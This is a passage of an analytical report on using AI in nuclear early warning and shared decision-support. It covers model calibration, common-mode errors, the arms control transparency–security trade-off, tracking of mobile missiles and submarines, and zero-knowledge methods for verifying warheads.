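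Developers can train software to recognise missiles using the many real rocket flights from space launches, missile tests and recent wars, but they have no examples of a large nuclear attack. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" the defence analyst Paul Scharre asked at a discussion reported by Breaking Defense (2025). "Thankfully, we don't have one." Developers therefore cannot test whether the software would recognise such an attack.

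Developers can train a model on simulated attacks, but simulations reflect their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the software might miss a real attack that began with three. It might also mistake a false alarm for a real attack if the alarm resembled the simulations. A model trained on simulations like the 1979 test software, and given the same corrupted data, could have rated that false attack an excellent match.

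Conditions in a war would also differ from those in the training data. Chambers and colleagues expected American warning sensors to be degraded by cyber or physical attacks when Russia would be most likely to attempt a disarming strike. Hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles do not follow the predictable arcs of ballistic missiles. A model that had performed well through years of peace could then fail when a government needed it most, and its peacetime record would be of little use in predicting the failure.

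Ideally, the software would become less confident as its data got worse, but machine-learning systems often do not, and can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit's request includes high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects, even when the data is degraded. Other sensors could sometimes justify that confidence, but at other times the software should report "unclear".

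A confidence score is well calibrated if alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real nine times out of ten. A score that is well calibrated in training can still be badly wrong in use. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet periods, and it learns to detect attacks as well as the satellite system in the earlier example, whose alarms have a likelihood ratio of 9,900. In the training data, an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 1 to 9,900 to 1, so the model reports 99.99% confidence. In a calm period, the same alarm means only a 9% chance of attack, because attacks are much rarer than in the training data.

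Developers could correct the score if they knew how likely an attack was before the evidence came in. In a shared system, the two governments would have to agree on the chance that one of them was about to attack the other, and revise it during a crisis. They could avoid this if the software reported only the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, and each government combined it with its own private estimate. This would be easier to negotiate, but officers would need to understand that evidence can be 9,900 times more likely if there is an attack without making an attack nearly certain.

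A warning system's false alarm rate is easier to test than its ability to detect attacks. To be 95% sure that a system gives a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours of attack-free data, or roughly three and a half years, with no false alarms. They could then run the recorded data through each new version instead of waiting again. To be equally sure that the system detects at least 99% of attacks, they would need about 300 attacks without a miss. They could simulate the attacks, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulations were.

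### When both rivals use one model

Two governments using the same model would share its mistakes. If the model falsely reported a Russian attack on the United States, Moscow would know the report was wrong, but it would also know that Washington had just received it. Russian commanders might raise their alert level in case the Americans retaliated. With separate systems, Moscow might not learn of the false alarm until it was over.

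A common-mode failure is particularly dangerous when it looks like confirmation. In the calm-period example, the satellite alarm meant a 9% chance of attack, and a second alarm from an independent radar raised this to about 99%. The radar was so persuasive because it gave false alarms in only 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. Now suppose that one model interprets both feeds, and that the second repeats the first one's false alarms half the time. The likelihood ratio of the second alarm becomes:

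0.95 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 1.9

The second alarm now less than doubles the odds, and the chance of an attack rises from 9% to only about 16%.

| Share of the first source's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

With the payoffs used earlier, launching makes sense only if the chance of an attack exceeds 75%. In a calm period, two alarms would raise the chance above 75% only if the second source repeated fewer than about 3% of the first one's false alarms. An officer who wrongly assumed that the sources were independent would estimate a 99% chance of attack when the true figure might be 16%.

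Even when shared errors make agreement between the two sources weak evidence, disagreement between them is still useful. In the crisis example, the satellite alarm put the chance of attack at 91%, and silence from an independent radar lowered it to 33%. If the radar feed repeated half of the satellites' false alarms, its silence would still lower the chance to about 50%, well below the threshold. But officers can see a conflict only if the system reports each sensor separately. Richter and Tom warn that a fused verdict can make it hard to tell which type of sensor made a detection, which undermines the American two-sensor rule.

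One remedy is to give each type of sensor its own algorithm and display the results side by side. Richter and Tom call this "dual algorithms" and would take it as a sign that a state still required two independent confirmations. Rivals could go further by each training their own model on data from their own sensors. The models would still make some of the same errors if both teams used similar simulations or the same public software, or if the same unusual weather caused both models to misread their data. The Defense Innovation Unit wants an open-source system, so even rivals that never cooperated might end up using some of the same code.

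Independent warning systems disagree more often. If each period in the example is an hour, independent satellites and radar would both give a false alarm in the same hour about once in 1,100 years. If the radar feed repeated half of the satellites' false alarms, they would do so about once every two years. But the independent systems would also contradict each other nine or ten times a year, almost always because one of them had given a false alarm. If each rival owned one of the systems, every contradiction could look like deception. The two governments would avoid these arguments if they shared a single model, but only because there would be no second system to contradict it, even when it was wrong.

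It would be safer to accept the disagreements and settle in advance how to handle them, for instance by treating any conflict between the systems as a reason to wait. However, the two systems together would confirm only about 94% of attacks, since the satellites in the example detect 99% and the radar 95%. A state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack might accept that, but one that feared losing most of its weapons would find it much harder and might prefer a single fast assessment.

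### Adoption in China, the United States and Russia

China may already be leaning towards the single verdict. The US Department of Defense assessed in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support a form of launch on warning, which Richter and Tom call an "early warning counterstrike" posture. China has the equipment to require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom think it probably does not.

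Richter and Tom draw their evidence from Chinese military and technical writing. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. People linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried to make detection faster and more automatic by combining data from several sensors. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. But Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards beyond a ban on automated retaliation. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Missed attacks are a natural worry for a country that long kept a small arsenal and could have lost much of it in a first strike. More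 recently, a Chinese official won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

This is good evidence of what Chinese engineers are working on, but weaker evidence of how China would decide to launch. Engineers publish technical solutions, while governments have good reason to keep their launch procedures secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot be confident whether China requires two confirmations. Some Chinese experts have also discussed the danger openly. In 2021, a writer in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. If the engineers' optimism reflects official thinking, Beijing might prefer shared software to slower procedures. But a rival would have difficulty judging a fused Chinese assessment without knowing which sensors had contributed to it.

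American officials support AI in early warning more openly than in launch decisions. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans still in control. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons had to stay with the president. Adoption seems slower than these statements suggest. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continued on protecting NC3 from cyberattack.

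AI may enter nuclear warning systems indirectly, through missile defence. The Space Force's Space Systems Command wants to integrate AI with missile defences and space-based tracking, and the United States is connecting missile defence sensors to its nuclear warning network. Hays notes that the main warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, while newer networks of many cheaper satellites may contribute data without it. Nobody has settled how much weight that data should carry, or how to certify AI that combines it with other warning data. An American warning could therefore come to depend on AI that nobody had approved specifically for nuclear use.

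Much less is publicly known about Russia. Its military inherited Soviet systems that used rule-based automation, including Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. Perimeter was built to issue launch orders rather than interpret warnings, so it is weak evidence of whether Russian warning crews now use machine learning. Kimball's remark that Russia is racing to adopt AI does not settle the question either.

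## How shared sensing can expose nuclear forces

Information that rivals share to calm a false alarm can also help one of them attack. A state might show that it is not preparing for war by letting its rival see that all its mobile missile launchers are in their garages, but the rival would then know which garages to destroy. This is the transparency–security trade-off. The evidence on it comes from a formal model, several historical arms control cases, and engineering estimates of how well satellites and sonar can find hidden weapons.

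### Why monitoring can make a deal impossible

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides money and may leave neither stronger. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare, but they find it incomplete because a state could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was keeping its word.

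In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. In every period the two divide something they both want, such as disputed territory, and events follow this order:

1. The monitoring state offers a division, or ends the game with an attack or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The arming state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
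3. If it has accepted, the arming state may secretly invest in new weapons. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, both sides know at once.
4. The monitoring state receives a signal that may reveal the investment.

Without a deal, the arming state invests whenever it can, because new weapons would force the monitoring state to offer it more. The monitoring state either tolerates this or responds with war or a build-up. Under a deal, the arming state promises not to invest in return for a better share, which it loses if the monitoring state catches it cheating.

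Such a deal has to meet two requirements. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worthwhile (the transparency requirement). What it learns must not give it an incentive to break the deal itself, by attacking or by building more weapons (the security requirement).

If the monitoring state relies only on its own spies and satellites, the security requirement does not matter, because it could learn just as much without a deal. A deal is then possible if and only if:

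δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The figures in the last column are illustrative. They are based on a disputed good worth 1 in each period, so with δ at 0.9 all periods together are worth 10.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the new weapons | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an investment | To be found |
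| S | What the two states together save by keeping the deal | 0.5 |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.02 |
| W | Value of conflict to the arming state once it has the new weapons | W − V = 3 |
| V | Value to the arming state if the deal collapses before it has them | |

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating. It loses a reward worth at most S if the investment succeeds, or if the investment fails and the monitoring state detects it. The right side is what it can expect to gain, a chance λ of improving its position by W − V, minus the cost k. With the example figures:

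0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5 ≥ −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3

0.045 + 0.405τ ≥ 0.25

τ ≥ 0.51

The monitoring state therefore needs about a 51% chance of detecting each investment. If the new weapons improved the arming state's position by 4 instead of 3 and nothing else changed, the monitoring state would need about a 73% chance. Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because breaking the ban would change the balance of power more.

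Suppose spies and satellites would detect only 30% of an arming state's investments. The state could raise that figure by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting its activities. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the monitoring state learned nothing else of military use, some level of openness short of perfect monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

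If the monitoring state also learns other useful information, openness has an upper limit. Beyond it, the monitoring state would gain so much by attacking, and the arming state so much by expelling the inspectors and arming, that no division could satisfy both. In the example, suppose that without a deal the monitoring state's position is worth 5.5 and the arming state's 4. The deal fails if the inspectors' discoveries make conflict worth more than about 5.7 to the monitoring state, so even a small military advantage would prevent a deal. If openness reaches this limit before detection is reliable enough, no amount of monitoring will produce a deal.

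### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, the agency that hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections of those sites could have revealed how to get past his guards. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

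Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. Their evidence that Saddam feared the inspections is strong, but it does not fully support this conclusion, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

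The Cold War offers a closer comparison, because the two sides and many of the weapons stayed the same. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreements, after satellites made it possible to count missiles from space. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) needed inspections because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes detectors developed for the treaty that distinguished missile types by the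 neutrons they emitted.

The INF case is good evidence that a better-designed sensor can ease the trade-off, although relations between the superpowers were also improving. It is harder to tell how often the trade-off prevents agreement. The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arms racing the trade-off caused.

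### From arms control to early warning

Coe and Vaynman's model covers weapons built over months or years, so the monitoring state has time to respond, while a leader facing a missile alarm has minutes. The model also includes missed detections but not false alarms, which are the main problem that shared warning data would address. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because an innocent state might still be punished. The 51% in the example therefore doesn't show how accurate a shared warning feed should be.

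The security requirement applies more directly, because a rival that learns where a launcher is hidden or which direction a radar cannot cover can use that knowledge regardless of its source. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to trust the third party to report honestly and keep their secrets, and the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that it would.

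New technology can make the trade-off better or worse. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, expects small satellites to make agreements more likely. They observe from outside a country's borders and need no permission, so using them to check an agreement exposes nothing new. A state also loses little by admitting inspectors to a base that already appears in commercial satellite images.

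She expects AI to make agreements less likely, even though it can search those images much faster than people can. Her main concern is "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what a monitor collects and prove that limit to the other side. A mounted camera has a fixed field of view and resolution, which both sides can check. A human inspector can look around and remember things. AI offers less demonstrable control than either, because the monitored state cannot tell what an algorithm might extract from the data, and the monitoring state will not want to reveal how the algorithm works. If a rival can combine many minor details, the monitored state no longer knows which ones it needs to hide.

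Vaynman also saw AI's unpredictable errors as a drawback. Models have become much more reliable since 2021, which weakens that objection but strengthens her argument about inference. A single day of shared launch reports might reveal very little, but after ten years of them, a rival's AI might be able to work out from the delays and omissions where the sensors performed badly.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that monitoring should separate evidence that a state is complying from the secrets around it, a property it calls filterability. The monitored state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Experts should also test how much the system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. Because a rival can store the output, a state has to consider what future AI might infer from it as well as what current AI can.

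Daley fears a vicious circle in which a state worried about spying restricts its data, the restrictions leave its rival unsure, and the rival demands more access, which makes the spying problem worse. He is writing about limits on training AI models, so applying his argument to missile warning is an inference. But the plans for the joint centre in Moscow had a similar problem, because the limits that protected each side's sensors would have made its reports harder for the other side to check. Cryptography might more precisely separate what a state needs to share from what it needs to keep secret, but governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

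### Finding missile launchers on the move

Silos are easy to find, so states that want a secure second strike also put missiles on trucks and submarines. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all spending sharply more to find mobile missiles, and warned that states might respond by building more of them. Better tracking could therefore harm arms race stability even if no state used it in an attack.

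To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to see it, recognise it and hit it before it moves. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) examine each step in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and places on land have both for only about 30% of hours on average. Two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at the same time for less than 1% of 2021.

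Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud, but they used to be too expensive for constant coverage. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large ones could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Covering it 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. They cover ground about a hundred times more slowly than the large ones, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

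Software then has to pick out the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry. In satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, target-recognition software trained on a single missile seen at an oblique angle failed when it had to find several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%. Image recognition has improved since then, but an attacker still could not test its software against disguises the enemy was saving for a war.

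Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In half an hour, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in any direction, which puts it somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If each warhead could disable launchers within 3 kilometres, an attacker would need more than 40 warheads to cover that area. These figures are illustrative, but Fetter and Sankaran also estimate that an attacker would need several dozen warheads for a launcher that can use several roads or drive off them, and up to a dozen for one confined to a single road. An attacker could instead send new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the defender might interfere with the signal, and today's warheads cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile.

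Horowitz raises similar objections in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously and pass their positions to its own forces while the defender was trying to hide them. He expects most attackers to hesitate because so much could go wrong. Even if tracking gave an attacker a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 8%. As AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out, the attacker would also have to destroy the other side's submarines and prevent a launch on warning.

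These objections are convincing for launchers that have already scattered but weaker for those still at their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker able to detect preparations to move the launchers might see a brief opportunity to strike first. A shared system that reported whether launchers were leaving their bases would provide this information. It could reassure a rival in calm periods, but in a crisis the rival could learn from it that its last chance to strike first was about to disappear.

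### Submarines and deception

Submarines are harder to find. Horowitz describes proposals to place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and to use AI to track the submarines that pass through. This would require a very large number of sensors, and small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Some people hope that radar satellites could detect the waves a submarine makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine might raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite could perhaps detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable waves.

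Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examines technologies including quantum sensors and sensors in space, and finds that only the use of AI to process sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, improves detection. He considers the improvement gradual and a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. Forecasting AI over decades is risky, but his conclusion depends less on the pace of AI than a similar forecast about satellite images would, because no software can recover a sound that never reaches a microphone.

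AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. Geist (2023), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay hidden. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine fabricated images, false signals and radar deception. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a state could put signs of fakery into its genuine signals, so that its rival's software could no longer learn to tell real signals from fake ones. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real one.

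Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Geist has the better argument about current forces, because a disarming strike fails if even a few weapons stay hidden. His argument is weaker for a small arsenal in a small country, which has fewer weapons to find and fewer places to hide them.

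Deception also undermines shared decision-support, because a state that protects its launchers by flooding its rival's sensors with false data will have difficulty persuading that rival to believe the data it shares. Successful deception may not reassure the state that uses it either. A government cannot inspect its rival's tracking software, so it may fear that the rival has seen through its decoys. Horowitz adds that the rival may overestimate its own software and take more risks in a crisis. Both governments could therefore act as if the forces were exposed when they were not.

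### A lower threshold for launching

States that believe their forces are vulnerable may change how they plan to use them. *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists several possible responses, including launching on warning, lowering the threshold for nuclear use and giving commanders advance authority to launch. The payoffs used earlier for a secure state can be adapted to show how large the effect might be, though the figures are again illustrative.

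| | Rival is attacking | Rival is not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −50 | −10 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 |

Launching under attack is now 50 points better than waiting, instead of 20, because a state that waited would lose most of its weapons. A mistaken strike is 10 points worse than waiting, instead of 60. If p is the chance of an attack, launching is better when 50p > 10(1 − p), so the chance of attack needed to favor launching falls from 75% to about 17%.

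In the crisis example, a silent radar lowered the chance of an attack from 91% to 33%. The secure state would then wait, but the vulnerable state would still launch. To bring the chance below 17%, silence from a second source would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.02. Even a feed that no one had falsified could therefore miss no more than about 2% of attacks. If it missed 1%, the vulnerable state's leader would also have to believe there was no more than about a 1% chance that an attacker would falsify it. The secure state could accept a falsification chance of up to about 27%, even with a feed that missed 5% of attacks.

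Much of this fall comes from lowering the estimated harm of a mistaken strike, which is the more questionable of the two changes. A leader might put that harm at 10 points only if war already seemed almost inevitable, or if a first strike seemed likely to disarm the rival. If it stayed at 60 and only the benefit of launching under attack rose, the threshold would be about 55%, and the state would still wait because the radar was silent. Exposed forces make false alarms more dangerous in either case, but they cancel the benefit of a second source only when leaders also think a mistaken strike would do relatively little harm.

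The same data from a shared decision-support system could lower both a state's estimate of the chance of an attack and its threshold for launching. If sharing exposed the state's forces enough to push that threshold below 33%, the state would launch despite the reassuring data.

### Sharing launches or locations

Data on missile launches and data on the location of forces carry different risks. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, so they cannot find a launcher parked in a forest. Fetter and Sankaran expect better warning satellites to generally strengthen deterrence but are less sure about better surveillance, which would help states verify agreements and avoid worst-case assumptions but could also threaten mobile forces.

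| Data a state might share | What it could clarify in an alarm | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Launches its sensors have detected | Whether both sides' sensors agree | Knowledge of the sensors' delays and blind spots |
| Whether its silos still hold missiles | Whether those missiles have left | Little about location, since silos are hard to hide |
| Where its mobile launchers are | Whether they have left their bases | Targets, until the launchers move |
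| Where its submarines are | Whether they have moved closer | Targets in what may be its most secure force |

Delaying the location data would protect individual launchers, since a day-old position is nearly useless for targeting a launcher that has moved. But the delayed data would be just as useless for checking whether a current alarm is real, and a long record of old positions could reveal regular routes and hiding places.

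Sharing launch data can be dangerous too, particularly for a state that depends on launching its missiles before an attack destroys them. If a rival learned that the state's satellites often missed launches from one part of the ocean, it could send its submarines there. Such a state might hide its sensors' weaknesses as carefully as another state hides its submarines. Russia refused to contribute its data to the temporary centre in Colorado partly for this reason. A state confident that its submarines would survive could safely reveal more about its warning system.

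Rivals could share an AI model that used only launch detections at much less risk to their forces, but it would have less evidence than a national system for telling a test from an attack. Adding the locations of launchers and submarines would help with that judgement, but would also give each side the information it needed to attack them.

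## Proving a fact without revealing the secret behind it

A government might want to assure its rival that all its mobile missile launchers are in their garages without revealing where the garages are. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In arms control, both sides would learn an agreed answer, such as "this object matches a declared warhead", but the inspectors would learn nothing about the warhead's design. The evidence for these methods comes from laboratory experiments, simulations and software prototypes, nearly all designed for checking warheads or avoiding satellite collisions. There is no public record of anyone testing them on missile warnings.

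A common illustration is a ring-shaped tunnel with a door at the far end that opens only with a password. A woman who claims to know the password walks in by the left or right branch while the checker is out of sight. The checker then comes to the fork and calls out which branch she must return by. If she knows the password, she can always obey, going through the door if necessary. If she is bluffing, she can obey only when she chose that branch on the way in. A bluffer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing 16 rounds of this test, yet the checker learns nothing about the password.

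### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Past treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are large enough to see. If arsenals became very small, or a treaty covered short-range weapons, inspectors might have to check the warheads themselves. Earlier designs used electronics that measured the warhead and displayed only "yes" or "no", but both sides had to trust that the electronics contained no hidden functions. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the sensitive measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes building and testing a version of it.

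A beam of neutrons passes through an object and strikes a row of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles remain, so a detector adds up everything it has been exposed to, without any electronics. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles a detector should show if nothing stood in the beam, for example 1,200.
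2. The host, working in private, exposes each detector in advance so that it already holds the bubbles that a genuine warhead would prevent.
3. The inspectors assign the preloaded sets of detectors at random to the warheads, one of which is a reference warhead that they already trust.
4. The host places each warhead in the beam, and the neutrons that get through add more bubbles.
5. Both sides count the bubbles.

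The numbers below are illustrative.

| Detector | Preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Middle | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 750 | 1,050 |
| Right | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 |

Chance alone would make each total vary by about 35 bubbles, the square root of 1,200, so a shortfall of 150 is hard to explain that way. If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see about 1,200 everywhere, which they could have predicted, so they learn none of the host's secrets. A fake would produce uneven totals that may reveal something about those secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

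A host could preload the detectors to match its fakes. Suppose it presents nine fakes alongside the reference warhead, with nine preloads that match the fakes and one honest preload that matches the reference warhead. If the inspectors happen to pair the honest preload with the reference warhead, which has a 1 in 10 chance, everything looks genuine. Otherwise something fails to match, and if the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second, independent round would cut its chance of escaping both to about 4%.

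The 2016 experiment used no nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues hid aluminium and steel cubes under a hood and exposed seven detectors ten times, for about four minutes each time. The matching arrangement gave totals about as even as a genuine object should. Three altered arrangements, including a mirror image, gave results that a genuine object would produce less than once in a million billion tests. The fourth alteration, which replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect, because a genuine object would give a result that uneven 1.3% of the time. Inspectors using a 5% threshold would have caught it but would also have rejected one genuine object in twenty, while inspectors using a 1% threshold would have accepted the fake.

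The experiment is good evidence that preloading hides an object's pattern, but weaker evidence that the method would catch a carefully designed fake warhead, because the team tested simple objects from one direction with neutrons of one energy. The inspectors would also need a reference warhead they could trust, perhaps one they had picked themselves from a deployed missile. A review by Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American nuclear weapons lab, pointed out that keeping track of that warhead between inspections would be difficult.

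### An instrument that inspectors can open

The preloaded detectors contain the host's secret before the inspection begins, so the inspectors cannot examine them freely. Marleau (2025), in the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, describes a design that avoids this problem. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single radiation detector, with a rotating mask around it. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the opposite half is solid, so when the mask reveals part of one object, it hides the same part of the other. If the objects are identical, the detector might record 700 counts from the first and 300 from the second at one angle, then 400 and 600 at another, but the total stays at about 1,000 as the mask turns. If the objects differ, the total rises and falls.

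Since no secret is stored in the instrument, the inspectors can look inside it and test it with a neutron source at a distance they choose. During the measurement, they learn only whether the total count at each mask position has set off an alarm by going above or below agreed limits.

*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test of the neutron version. The team moved pairs of radiation sources in circles so that each source would look like a ring. The two rings had the same radius in matching pairs, and their radii differed by 2 centimetres in the others. Over twenty trials, the alarm rates were consistent with the model's predictions, and the team judged them high enough to encourage states to comply.

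In August 2025 the Sandia team took neutron and gamma-ray versions of the instrument to the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas. They measured two assemblies built like nuclear weapons but without the high explosives. Marleau reports that the data from both instruments demonstrated a match and a mismatch. This may not have been a full rehearsal of an inspection, because the team's plan allowed it to measure one object twice to produce the match if it could not get an identical pair. The assemblies are still much closer to a real warhead than metal cubes or moving sources are.

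The secrecy is also imperfect. The detector has some width, so the edges of the mask cast partial shadows on it, and the count fluctuates slightly even when the objects are identical. Marleau warns that someone who saved the data from many repeated measurements might learn sensitive details of the design. Protecting the design would therefore depend as much on limiting how often inspectors could measure and what they could keep as on the mask.

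### A neural network instead of a reference warhead

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (April 2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing the reference warhead with a neural network that decides whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. They object that a reference may leak secrets and that inspectors can use it only to check warheads of the same design.

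All the data came from simulations. A neutron source makes some of the uranium in the warhead split and release more neutrons. These pass through a plastic board with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled with plastic rods in a secret, random pattern. The board scatters the neutrons before they reach an array of bubble detectors. The readings clearly showed a round object without the board, but adding it hid the shape.

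The network learned from simulated readings labelled "real" or "fake". One "real" warhead was based on a published model containing 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In the fakes, the researchers reduced the enrichment to 49% or removed 4 kilograms of the uranium. Lyu and colleagues report that the trained network could tell real from fake, but they give no accuracy percentage or rates for the two kinds of error. The scheme's performance therefore cannot be compared with that of the Princeton or Sandia systems.

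The network also classified loose uranium as a real warhead when the mass and enrichment matched. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the network's answer does not depend on the secret design. But it would be a serious weakness in a disarmament treaty, since a state could present lumps of uranium as warheads, get credit for dismantling them and keep the real ones.

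Lyu and colleagues' main evidence of secrecy is that the scrambled images no longer look like a warhead. But the inspectors would enter the neutron counts into the program themselves, so they would have data that varied with the object, whereas they learn nothing from the flat totals in the Princeton method. They might recover some of the shape by combining many measurements made through different boards. Lyu and colleagues did not test such an attack, nor did they report a trial with real uranium or foreign inspectors. Both sides would also have to agree on the simulations and train the network together. The paper shows that Chinese nuclear scientists are working on how to prove compliance without exposing a design, although this is little evidence of what Beijing would accept.

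### Sealed declarations

Governments could also exchange sealed records of where their warheads are and what happens to them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a working prototype for the United States and Russia. Each warhead has a digital "passport" that records every move, repair or inspection, along with the time, place and people responsible.

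When something happens to a warhead, its owner records the event and sends the rival a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The owner makes it by combining the record with secret random numbers and running the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters. The rival cannot work back from the string to the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different string. Each new record also includes the previous record's string, so the owner cannot rewrite the warhead's history.

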